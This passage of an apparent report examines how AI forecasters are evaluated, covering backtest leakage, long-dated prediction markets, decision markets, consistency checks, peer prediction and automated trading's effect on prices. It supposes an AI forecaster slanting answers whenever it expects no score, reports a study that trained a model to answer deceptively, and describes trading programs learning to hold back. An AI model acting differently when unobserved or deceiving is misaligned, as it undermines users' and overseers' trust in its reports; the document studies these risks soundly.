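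Sorting the questions by date removes that problem but, as Paleka and colleagues explain, leaves another. By the time the model reaches a question about November, it has already learned from training what happened up to October. It is supposed to forecast ten months ahead, but in practice it forecasts only one month ahead. It therefore gets little practice at long forecasts, and its training scores overstate how well it makes them.

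Developers could collect the model's forecasts for the whole year before training it on any of them. This would keep the training from leaking outcomes into the forecasts, but a year of history would provide only one round of training. Paleka and colleagues would like a method that penalises memorising particular events, but they do not offer one.

### The 2024 claims of human-level forecasting

Three papers from 2024 suggested that AI forecasting was close to human ability or beyond it. Halawi and colleagues titled theirs *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. Schoenegger and colleagues reported that the combined forecasts of twelve models rivalled a human crowd. Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety, made the strongest claim in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*.

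Halawi and colleagues made the most careful claim, since their system still fell short of the crowd. The early-resolving questions in their dataset, described earlier, probably made that gap look somewhat smaller than it was. The main weakness of Schoenegger and colleagues' study was that it used only 31 questions. Lu cites a calculation that a noticeably noisier forecaster would beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

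The claim of superhuman forecasting depended on a backtest in which GPT-4o searched old news through a filter that didn't reliably remove later information. Halawi also publicly questioned whether the model's knowledge stopped at its official cutoff, and staff at FutureSearch wrote a rebuttal of such claims. Paleka and colleagues concede that nobody has proved that these flaws changed the results. But a test in which the AI might have seen the answers is too weak to support a claim that it beats human forecasters.

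In live tests, which soon gave clearer evidence, Metaculus' professionals were still clearly ahead of the best bots in mid-2025, and near-parity came only in 2026. In 2025, Lu extended the trend in model scores and estimated that AI would reach the level of superforecasters before May 2027. That estimate has held up better than the announcement that AI had already passed them.

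## Questions that no market can settle

Every test described so far depends on somebody eventually settling the question, but many important questions are settled too late or not at all. People who need a forecast now of whether a major ocean current will collapse by 2070 can't wait for the answer. The evidence that would show whether a virus first infected people at a market or in a laboratory may be gone. Nobody can settle how a rent cap would affect a city's rents unless the city adopts one, and even then nobody can observe the same city without the cap. People may never agree on whether a peace deal was fair, however much they know.

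### Events a decade away

An exchange can list a contract on a distant event and wait for the outcome, but a long wait can make the price almost meaningless. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening within ten years, the exchange pays no interest, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is then worth 68 cents today. A YES contract is worth 5% of that, so traders who know the true chance won't pay more than about 3 cents for it. A NO contract is worth 95% of that, or about 64 cents. Selling YES amounts to buying NO, so the same traders won't sell YES for less than about 36 cents, and they have no reason to correct a price anywhere between those two limits.

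Well-informed traders therefore have no reason to correct any price between 3 and 36 cents. The midpoint, nearly 20 cents, implies a probability four times the true one. The range is 32 cents wide whatever the event's probability, compared with 4 cents for a contract that settles in a year. The long wait for settlement also discourages people from trading at all. A new pair of YES and NO contracts costs a dollar and is worth 68 cents, so two traders who both want a 4% annual return will create one only if their probabilities differ by at least 48 percentage points. Someone who expects to resell soon may still buy, but they are relying on a later trader to tie up money instead.

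Exchanges have begun to pay interest for this reason. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, but only to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250. In March 2026, Polymarket was paying 4%, but only on a short list of markets, such as the 2028 presidential election and whether certain leaders would leave office before 2027. In May, Interactive Brokers advertised 3.83% on contracts from the ForecastEx exchange. Its teaching material uses the national debt in 2035 as an example of a question that suits these contracts.

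Interest on a position can shrink this range considerably. If the position earns 3.5% and the trader wants 4%, the ten-year range shrinks from 32 cents to about 5, with buyers at up to 4.8 cents and sellers from about 9.5. For a trader who would otherwise expect 10% a year from shares, it shrinks only from 61 cents to 46. The exchanges can also change their rates at any time, so traders can't count on them for a decade.

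A Kalshi contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars by August 2099 shows the effect. According to the dataset *kalshi scraper*, NO traded between 87 and 90 cents in April 2026. If the position earned no interest, a buyer who wanted a 4% annual return could justify paying 90 cents only if they expected to receive the $1 payout, or have a chance to resell, in less than three years.

In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) tested the policy on 400 simulated markets. Ten copies of GPT-5.2 traded in each market, five instructed to have a high tolerance for risk and five a medium tolerance. Each copy received a private sample of 200 random draws from the event's true probability, which was 5% or 95%. After ten rounds of trading, the copies put their remaining cash into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one averaging 10%.

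| Time to settlement | Interest on positions | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in the market | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 74.9% | 1.3 cents |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 16.9% | 2.7 cents |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 61.6% | 2.3 cents |

The two-year wait drove away most of the money but added less than a point to the error. An economic model that Maresca adapted had predicted about 6 points, and an earlier study of the exchange Intrade had found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days to run. Maresca suggests that the problem may be overstated, because real traders also know less about distant events and the older study could not separate this effect from that of the wait itself. That is plausible for two years, but the simulation left out cautious traders, who had hardly traded in pilot runs, and by the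 calculation above, the range of uncorrected prices is more than four times as wide at ten years as at two.

Paying interest on traders' positions can improve a price, but it doesn't make the question resolve sooner. Nobody will know until 2036 whether an AI's forecast of an event that year was better than today's price. For now, most of the money on these exchanges is on questions that resolve much sooner. *Prediction Market Open Interest Hits $1B* (Chepkova, 2026) reports on capital locked in "long-dated" bets, meaning positions that stay open for weeks or months.

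### Why a conditional price is not an effect

An exchange can turn a "what if" question into a conditional contract, which returns everyone's money if the condition isn't met. The price of "more than 10,000 deaths, if the government closes schools" is the chance of that many deaths in the futures where schools close. The difference between that price and the price for the futures where schools stay open may not be the effect of closing them. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, point out that a useful health measure can look harmful in this comparison, because governments may adopt it only when many people are dying.

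The following numbers are invented.

| | Severe epidemic | Mild epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this epidemic | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that schools close | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of over 10,000 deaths if they close | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of over 10,000 deaths if they stay open | 80% | 10% |

Closing schools reduces the risk in both kinds of epidemic. But most closures happen in severe ones, so a perfectly accurate market prices the contract on deaths at 49 cents if schools close and 24 cents if they don't. Anyone who took the difference as the effect of closing schools would conclude that it doubles the risk. If the government decided by tossing a coin, the same market would price the contract at 32.5 cents with closures and 45 cents without, and the difference would be the true effect.

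The problem gets worse when someone uses the prices to decide. A decision market combines a conditional market for each option with a rule for choosing between them. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises a result by Othman and Sandholm, who showed that in some decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can still profit by causing a bad one.

Suppose a city will build whichever of two bus schemes has the higher market price for success. Scheme A has a 60% chance of success but trades at 40 cents, while B has a 70% chance and trades at 70 cents. A trader who knows these chances could buy A until it reaches 60 cents, but the city would then build B and cancel all bets on A, so the trader would make no profit. If the trader also sells B down to 50 cents, the city builds A. The trader loses nothing on the cancelled bets on B, and the bets on A are worth more than the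 trader paid.

Computer scientist Yiling Chen and colleagues worked out a fix that makes the choice partly random. The city gives every option some chance of being selected, and gives better-looking options a higher chance. *Replication Markets* (2020) explains that the market must then multiply traders' gains and losses on the selected option by 1/p, where p is the probability that option had of being selected. Bets on an option with a 10% chance therefore win or lose ten times as much but count only a tenth of the time. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), this gives forecasters the same expected payoff as separate ordinary markets, so the trader in the example gains nothing by pushing B down and risks a loss if the city builds B.

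This repair requires the decision-maker to sometimes choose an option that looks worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. If the worse option has only a 1% chance of being chosen, the city rarely suffers, but the market has to multiply bets on it by 100, and traders need enough money to cover losses on that scale. A company testing web pages could accept this, but a government deciding whether to go to war could not. Even simple conditional questions have found few users so far. Schwarz, who used to work at Metaculus, writes in Asterisk that the site tried them but the people who use forecasts didn't adopt them.

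### Checking an AI's answers against each other

When no outcome is available, researchers can still check whether an AI's answers fit together. If it gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone could sell it both contracts at 60 cents, collect $1.20 and never pay out more than a dollar. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit that such a trader could guarantee. If an AI gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the guaranteed profit against a standard automated market maker is

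−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. It is about 0.01 when they are 50% and 60%, the threshold at which the researchers count a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on 58% of questions from forecasting platforms.

The researchers ran ten kinds of consistency check on models from 2024 and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. A high correlation in the table means less consistent models were also less accurate.

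| Check | Platform questions | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B if A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general exam, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check did very well, but it is the best of ten checks measured on only about a dozen forecasting setups. Some of its lead is probably luck. The last row is another reason for caution, because models that do well on exams also tend to forecast well, and the combined checks predict accuracy only a little better than exam results do. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66, so the checks probably do add some information beyond exam results.

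An AI can also pass consistency checks without knowing anything. If it answers 50% to every question, it passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly. The researchers built a forecaster that asks itself related questions and adjusts its answers until nobody could profit from the differences between them. It became more consistent on the checks used to make these adjustments, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Training a model to pass such checks might have the same result. The simple checks may already be much less useful, since Yang and colleagues found that most of the models in Prophet Arena scored very well on two of them.

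If an AI's answers are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, and we can know this immediately, even for events decades away. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks based on questions that settle by 2028. By then, it should be clearer whether consistency also predicts accuracy over several years. But consistent answers can all be wrong. For example, an AI that is far too confident about fusion power can still give consistent answers if it is overconfident to a matching degree on every related question.

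### Scoring forecasters against one another

Another approach replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed and colleagues proposed a method called reciprocal scoring in 2021. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately, and each member earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If members expect the other group to be competent, their best guess at its median should be close to their best guess at the truth.

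Reciprocal scoring breaks down when a forecaster has information that the other group may lack. Suppose everyone starts at 20%, and one forecaster finds a document that raises her estimate to 60%. If she thinks there is an even chance that the other group has found it too, she expects their median to be either 60% or 20%. She then minimises her expected squared error by answering 40%, which reflects only half of her update. Reciprocal scoring also can't detect an error that both groups share. Two groups of copies of the same AI model would agree closely and earn high scores on almost any question.

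Srinivasan and colleagues designed the self-resolving market to deal with hidden information. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the probability from q₀ to q receives

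r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Someone who moves the market's forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.09 if it is 50%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because those just before the end would otherwise have a good chance of profiting by misleading the final forecaster. For everyone else, enough new information should arrive after their forecast to cancel out the effect of any attempt to mislead. To get an average of 50 scored forecasts and 10 with a flat fee, a designer would end the market with probability 1/60 after each forecast.

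Under the paper's assumptions, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Forecasters who collude by all repeating the first number earn nothing. But the assumptions are demanding. The forecasters must be perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and each bring new evidence whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that the shared starting beliefs are necessary for honesty. Language models trained on much the same text may come closer to sharing beliefs than people do, but for the same reason their errors are related. Each forecast would reinforce a mistake in their shared training text instead of cancelling it out.

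The paper reports no test with real forecasters. One market came close to such a test by accident, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). Researchers had opened a market on which scientific studies would replicate, and settled it at its final prices when the replications took far too long. The market turned out to be right about 75% of the studies. But the traders had expected to be paid on real results, so this is weak evidence of how accurate a market would be if everyone knew that only other people's forecasts counted. The same paper compares a self-resolving market to a bubble, in which the price depends only on what people expect others to pay.

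Peer prediction has been tested more directly on language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) rewards a model's answer for helping a separate model, the expert, predict what other models will answer. If the expert gives model B's answer a 20% chance before reading model A's answer and a 40% chance afterwards, model A scores ln(0.40/0.20), or 0.69. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess which mistakes others will make, while a made-up answer is little help in predicting anything.

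They tested this on about 37,000 exam questions in 85 fields, such as mathematics, medicine and law, and ignored the known answers until the end. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert model about a sixtieth of its size. The retrained model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. Retraining it on a much larger model's direct judgments of which answers were good worked less well. In another test, models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold.

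These results are a problem for proposals that rely on an AI judge. *Evidence Markets* (2026), for example, describes a market that pays traders for evidence as well as predictions. A language model checks the evidence they submit, and the market settles based on it. The paper treats peer prediction as unsuitable for that job and adds stakes that traders can lose. Stakes may discourage careless submissions, but they won't help much if a capable AI can write false evidence that the judge reliably accepts.

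Peer prediction is vulnerable to collusion. Qiu and colleagues' proofs cover one participant lying while the others are honest, and they leave the case of several lying together largely open. In the retraining experiment, three of the four models supplying answers had no instruction to deceive, and the questions had correct answers that capable models often reach independently. For 2050, different models may give similar forecasts because they were all trained on the same popular predictions. An answer that repeats those predictions would then predict the other models' answers very well, whether or not it is true.

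### From a good record to an unsettled question

That leaves the AI's record on settled questions as the main reason to believe it on unsettled ones. This inference works only if whatever made the AI accurate before also applies to the new question. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) makes a small inference like this when it adjusts political experts' forecasts for pessimism before presenting them alongside those of three AI systems. The adjustment improves the forecasts only if the experts are as pessimistic about the new questions as they were about the ones used to measure their pessimism.

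Human forecasting skill lasted from one season of the ACE tournament to the next, but the questions in those seasons were similar and covered similar periods. Even on short-term questions, AI forecasters did better against the market at some stages than at others in *TimeSeek*, and search helped them only on some topics in *Hindcast*. No AI forecaster has a ten-year record, because language models that can forecast are only a few years old. A ten-year backtest would need a model trained on nothing written since 2016, and such models are far weaker than the ones people want to trust.

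A forecasting habit that works over a month can fail badly over a decade, and scores on monthly questions would not reveal the problem. Suppose a government has a 1% chance of falling each month. An AI that always expects things to stay as they are would score very well on monthly questions about it. But the chance that the government falls within ten years is 70%. If the AI's habit leads it to say 10%, its expected Brier score is 0.57, more than twice as bad as always answering 50%.

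The AI may also have relied on market prices, and questions that no market can settle have no useful price. The baseline models on ForecastBench, for example, lost nearly all their apparent skill on market questions when they couldn't see the price. Someone who trusted their scores and then asked them about 2050 would be badly misled. A record made without access to prices is therefore much better evidence of how well an AI will forecast such questions.

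Finally, a forecaster may try harder, or answer more honestly, when it expects to be scored. *Replication Markets* describes this problem in human traders. Its organisers could replicate only a few of the studies in their markets, and they worried that traders who guessed which ones would concentrate on those and neglect the rest. An AI often doesn't have to guess, because the prompt can include this information. The evaluation prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), for example, tells the model that it will be rewarded under the Brier scoring rule. Even without such a notice, a question's deadline suggests whether anyone will check the answer soon, which is more likely if the deadline is next month than if it is in 2050.

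A longer record of accurate forecasts on scored questions can't rule out that an AI system slants its answers whenever it expects no score. Suppose that one in ten systems with good records does this, perhaps to please its users, and is otherwise as accurate as the rest. After another thousand accurate forecasts on scored questions, the chance that a given system is one of these is still one in ten, because both kinds produce the same record. Telling them apart would require questions that the AI can't recognise as scored or unscored.

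Random checks solve much of the problem for questions that are expensive to settle. An organisation that asks an AI about 1,000 scientific claims can test 50 of them, chosen by lottery after the AI has answered, which gives the AI a reason to answer all 1,000 carefully. This doesn't work for a forecast about 2070, which nobody can check yet. But if an AI forecasts the collapse of an ocean current, researchers can also ask it to predict measurements of the current's strength over the next few years, and to state beforehand how each possible result would change its long-range forecast. They can then score the predictions against the measurements and check whether the AI revises its forecast as it said it would. Accurate short-range predictions are some reason to believe the long-range forecast, since both depend on understanding the same ocean. They are a weaker reason if the collapse depends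 on a threshold that the current has not yet come near.

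## What a price shows once AI systems set it

An AI's forecasts on settled questions are often compared with market prices. This comparison is easiest to interpret when people set the prices, but AI systems now trade on the same exchanges, so prices may partly reflect the forecasts of systems much like the one being tested.

### How much trading is automated

The best count of automated trading covers Polymarket, whose trades are on a public blockchain. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) examined 1.65 billion trades between September 2025 and mid-August 2026. It classed a wallet as automated if it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Of 2.3 million wallets, 12,685 (about 0.5%) qualified, but they made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money traded. By August 2026, trades with an automated wallet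 on at least one side made up 49% of the money traded, up from about a quarter a year earlier.

Automated wallets have the largest share of trading in bets that are about to settle, such as five-minute bets on the price of bitcoin. They accounted for 55% of the money in trades made less than 15 minutes before settlement, but only 16% of the money in trades made more than a week before. The test also misses slow programs. An AI that researches a question for an hour and trades twice a day would count as a person, so nobody knows how much trading comes from AI systems that forecast.

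Bloomberg used a looser definition from Joshua Della Vedova, a finance researcher. According to The Edge Singapore, it counts any wallet that averages 50 trades per active day or makes 1,000 in total. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* reports that, by this measure, 5% of wallets produced 75% of Polymarket's volume since the start of 2025. The definition probably includes some people who trade often. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) found that 11% of the accounts it sampled from popular markets made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks.

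The two counts differ on profits. Bloomberg's high-volume accounts made $131 million, most of it earned by 823 of them. Bitquery's automated wallets lost about $473,000 before fees, but that figure covers only markets that opened and settled within nine days in August. Neither result suggests that bots are better at predicting events. According to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, Della Vedova found that ordinary traders picked the winning side more often than bots but lost money because they bought later at worse prices.

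Much less is known about Kalshi, although it had 80.5% of prediction-market volume in one week of September 2026 (ReadWrite, *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B*, 2026). Its trade data don't identify users, as *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't count its bots. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reports that hedge funds are testing models there, though an economist attributes most of the growth to parlays, which are bets on several events at once.

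Many bots make no forecasts. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) studied arbitrage on Polymarket, which means trades that profit whatever the outcome. If three candidates are the only possible winners and their YES contracts cost 30, 35 and 30 cents, a program can buy all three for 95 cents and collect a dollar. It can also compare related markets. If YES costs 40 cents on "Team A wins" and 45 cents on "Team A wins by two goals or more", it can buy YES on the first for 40 cents and NO on the second for 55, and at least one of them will pay a dollar.

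Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage between April 2024 and April 2025. The top three wallets placed over 10,200 bets and made $4.2 million, according to DL News. Arbitrage makes prices consistent with one another, but not necessarily accurate.

Other programs do forecast, including those of Preseen and FutureSearch. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes Polystrat, an AI agent that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user.

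### How the comparison becomes circular

Suppose traders think an event is 40% likely, while AI models would estimate 60% from their own research. If only people trade, the price is 40 cents. If another AI forecasts 40% without seeing the price, it has matched human judgment independently. If its forecasts score better than the price over many outcomes, it has information or judgment that the traders lacked.

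If a model reads the market price before forecasting, a forecast that matches the price may just be a copy of it. A model that predicts real outcomes more accurately than the price still improves on human judgment, as long as people set the price. Once models start to trade, the price no longer reflects human judgment alone, so beating it no longer shows the same thing.

In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the price is roughly the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Let w be the AI models' share of the money, h the average belief of the human traders, and s what the models' own research suggests. If each model gives the price a weight of a in its forecast and its own research the rest, the price settles at

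q = ((1 − w)h + w(1 − a)s) / (1 − wa).

The next table compares the market with a new model that forecasts 60% without seeing the price. It uses h = 40%, s = 60% and a = 0.5, and assumes that the people are right.

| AI share of the money | Price | New model's squared distance from the price | New model's expected edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0 cents | 0.040 | −0.040 |
| 50% | 46.7 cents | 0.018 | −0.036 |
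| 90% | 56.4 cents | 0.001 | −0.013 |

The new model is equally wrong in every row, with an expected Brier score of 0.28 against outcomes. It appears to improve because earlier models have moved the price towards the same mistake. By the last row, it matches the market almost perfectly.

If the models are right and the people wrong, the distortion is in the opposite direction. A new model that correctly forecasts 60% has an expected edge of 0.04 when only people trade, but only 0.001 when AI systems hold 90% of the money. Matching or beating the market then means little more than matching or beating other models. Outcomes remain an independent standard, so anyone who publishes an AI's edge over the market should also publish the scores of both against outcomes.

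If only models trade and they all copy the price, w and a both equal 1, and any price satisfies the equation. Real markets are far from that extreme, but training can bring them closer to it. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the best approximation to the true probabilities when it doesn't use outcomes. That is reasonable while people set the prices, but if models trained this way later trade, their errors can enter the prices used to train the next models.

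### Many models, few independent opinions

How badly a price suffers depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If n forecasters have errors of equal variance σ², and any two of those errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For k independent forecasters it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

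k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, either 100 or a million models count as about two independent ones, because k can never exceed 1/ρ. A market with thousands of AI traders may therefore reflect very few independent opinions.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured these correlations with small open-weight models on TruthfulQA, a quiz about popular misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions.

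| Forecasters | Error correlation | Ten count as |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Three leading companies' models (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| People in a crowd (typical range cited by Spiro) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.7 to 5.3 |

Begin and colleagues had ten copies of a Llama model trade with one another. The market was right on 67.6% of questions, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, and using 40 copies didn't help. Much of the similarity came from a common stage of training that steers models towards answers people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75.

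The correlation Spiro found overstates how much the models share mistakes. He defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so it includes surprises nobody could have foreseen. Suppose several forecasters predict the same coin tosses, and each independently says 30% or 70% at random instead of the correct 50%. Their mistakes are independent, but their errors by his measure would have a correlation of 0.86 because they are all compared with the same unpredictable outcomes.

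His own figures allow a rough correction. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, and the three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, so unavoidable surprise can explain at most about half of the models' squared error. After removing that much, the correlation between their remaining mistakes is still about 0.5. Some of that correlation comes from all three models lacking information that a web search could provide, since the prompts contained only the question and some background. All three also overestimated the chance of YES, by 7 to 14 points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

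Exam questions avoid the problem of chance outcomes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study of more than 300 language models in which the larger and more accurate ones made the most similar errors. If that holds for forecasting, better models may bring less diversity to the market.

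Shared errors also limit how much accuracy improves when forecasting models built by hand are combined. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combining 28 COVID-19 models reduced their error by 34%, whereas independent and unbiased models would have reduced it by 97%. About one and a half equally good independent models would achieve the same 34% reduction.

Adding a different kind of model can improve a combined forecast more than adding a better one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Removing Grok 4 from the best combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, although Grok ranked only third by itself. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other.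 The researchers chose and scored the combination on the same questions and reported no confidence intervals, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

A pooling scheme can also give less weight to models that add nothing. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a model does best by staking in proportion to its expected scoring advantage over the others. A copy of a model already in the pool should have little expected advantage, so it should stake little. An ordinary exchange has no such rule, and one developer can trade through a hundred accounts.

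AI errors can also reach a price through human traders who consult the same chatbots. Spiro looked for this on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd moved towards the models' later forecasts, but not significantly more than its movement towards the truth would explain (p = 0.36). This is weak evidence that chatbots did not sway the crowd, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate, and it used the first crowd forecast after February 1, 2023, when few people can have been using chatbots to forecast. In the stock market, *Unanimously Bullish* cites evidence that trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch.

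### What cheap research does to prices

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices can't fully reflect information that is costly to gather. If they did, anyone could learn that information from the price for free, and nobody could profit from research. Traders would stop doing the research, and the price would no longer contain the information. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough for traders to recover the cost of their research.

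Suppose researching a question takes $200 worth of a person's time, and 2,000 contracts are on offer near the current price. The research pays only if the price is wrong by more than 10 cents. AI makes research much cheaper. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that a FutureSearch forecast took five minutes and cost him $8. At that cost, an error of 0.4 cents would cover the research, and trading fees become the larger obstacle.

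The effect is greatest in thin markets. If only 200 contracts are on offer, the person would need the price to be wrong by a full dollar, which is impossible, but the AI would need it to be wrong by only 4 cents. AI traders could therefore correct prices on questions that no professional would bother with, and might remove known biases such as the overpricing of long shots.

But cheap research mostly covers what somebody has already written down. Suppose a reporter spends $1,000 interviewing dockworkers and learns that a 40-cent contract is worth 50 cents. She has to buy 10,000 contracts at 40 cents to recover the $1,000. If AI traders notice her buying and push the price to 50 cents after she has bought 3,000, she loses $700 overall and probably won't do the interviews next time. The price then reflects existing information sooner but incorporates less new information.

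Research on other financial markets suggests that AI traders could make prices either more or less informative. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Weller showing that algorithmic trading can discourage traders from gathering information, and a 2025 paper by Dugast and Foucault in which abundant data makes prices more informative. Prices in prediction markets could improve where the relevant facts are online and get worse where someone has to go and find them.

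### Have prices become more accurate?

Simulations show that AI traders can make prices more accurate in favourable conditions. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language models traded an asset alongside traders who acted at random. The price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the models' share of trading rose, for all three families of models tested. But the models' agreement helped because they could accurately tell how far the price was from that value. The simulation can't show what happens when they share a mistake.

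Galanis gave AI traders the harder task of combining information that none of them had alone. Each market had three traders, whose private clues together revealed whether a contract would pay. He ran 1,772 of these markets with eight language models, at four levels of difficulty. At the two easiest levels, the typical market gave the correct outcome a probability of almost 100%. This fell to 73% at the third level and to 50%, no better than a coin toss, at the hardest, where traders had to reason through several layers of what the others knew. People also find this kind of reasoning difficult.

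In April 2026 Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did better at the three easier levels but not at the hardest, where prices had previously put a high probability on the wrong answer and now tended to stay near 50%. His results suggest that AI traders are most useful to a market when they have different information. A hundred copies of one model, each reading a different local newspaper, could add more information to a price than ten different models reading the same article.

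Nobody seems to have published a comparison from a real exchange that isolates the effect of AI traders on accuracy. Bürgi and colleagues found that Kalshi's long-shot bias seemed weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, but they did not link this to AI. Comparing an exchange's Brier scores from year to year wouldn't isolate the effect, because the mix of questions also changes. An exchange could measure it by barring automated accounts from a random selection of new markets and comparing the accuracy of prices in those markets with the accuracy in the rest.

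### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Prices can also become less informative if informed traders hold back. Suppose two traders know that a 40-cent contract is worth 70 cents. Every 100 contracts they buy raise the price by a cent and, for simplicity, they pay the final price for all of them. If they compete, each buys 1,000 contracts, the price reaches 60 cents and each makes $100. If each buys only 750, the price stops at 55 cents and each makes $112.50. Holding back therefore earns them more, but it leaves the price further from 70 cents. It is also hard to sustain, because either trader could make about $127 by buying 1,125 while the other still bought 750.

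*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) shows that simple learning programs can reach such an outcome without communicating. In the paper's simulations, several informed traders buy and sell a series of short-lived assets alongside people who trade at random and a market maker who sets the price. Each informed trader is a Q-learning program, which is much simpler than a language model. It keeps a table of how profitable each size of trade has been in each situation and usually picks the best, though it sometimes tries a random trade instead, less often as time goes on.

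When there is little random trading, the programs learn to use the price as a signal. At first they all trade aggressively, which lowers everyone's profits. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that cautious trading earns more after a moderate price movement, because the others are cautious too. Caution keeps price movements moderate, so the pattern continues. After a sharp price movement, aggressive trading still earns the most, and all the programs switch to it. The switch punishes any program that broke the pattern, although nobody designed it to.

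When random trading makes prices too noisy for this, the programs often still hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. If a large trade that is profitable on average loses money through bad luck, a program lowers its estimate of the trade's profit and stops making it, so the estimate is never corrected. Good luck doesn't cause the same lasting error, because the program repeats the trade and soon corrects its estimate. The programs are most likely to abandon large trades because those have the largest unlucky losses.

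Under either mechanism, prices respond less to what the informed traders know. An earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues reports that the market can also become less liquid. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. The distinction may matter in court, but the price misleads people who rely on it just as much without an agreement.

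The signalling mechanism probably carries over poorly to prediction markets. Dou and colleagues' programs received each asset's true value after every period, so they could detect whether the price had moved too sharply. Programs trading in a prediction market would learn only whether the event happened, which is weak evidence of whether 55 or 60 cents was the right price. The learning flaw doesn't depend on knowing the true value and could affect any program that learns by trial and error from its own profits.

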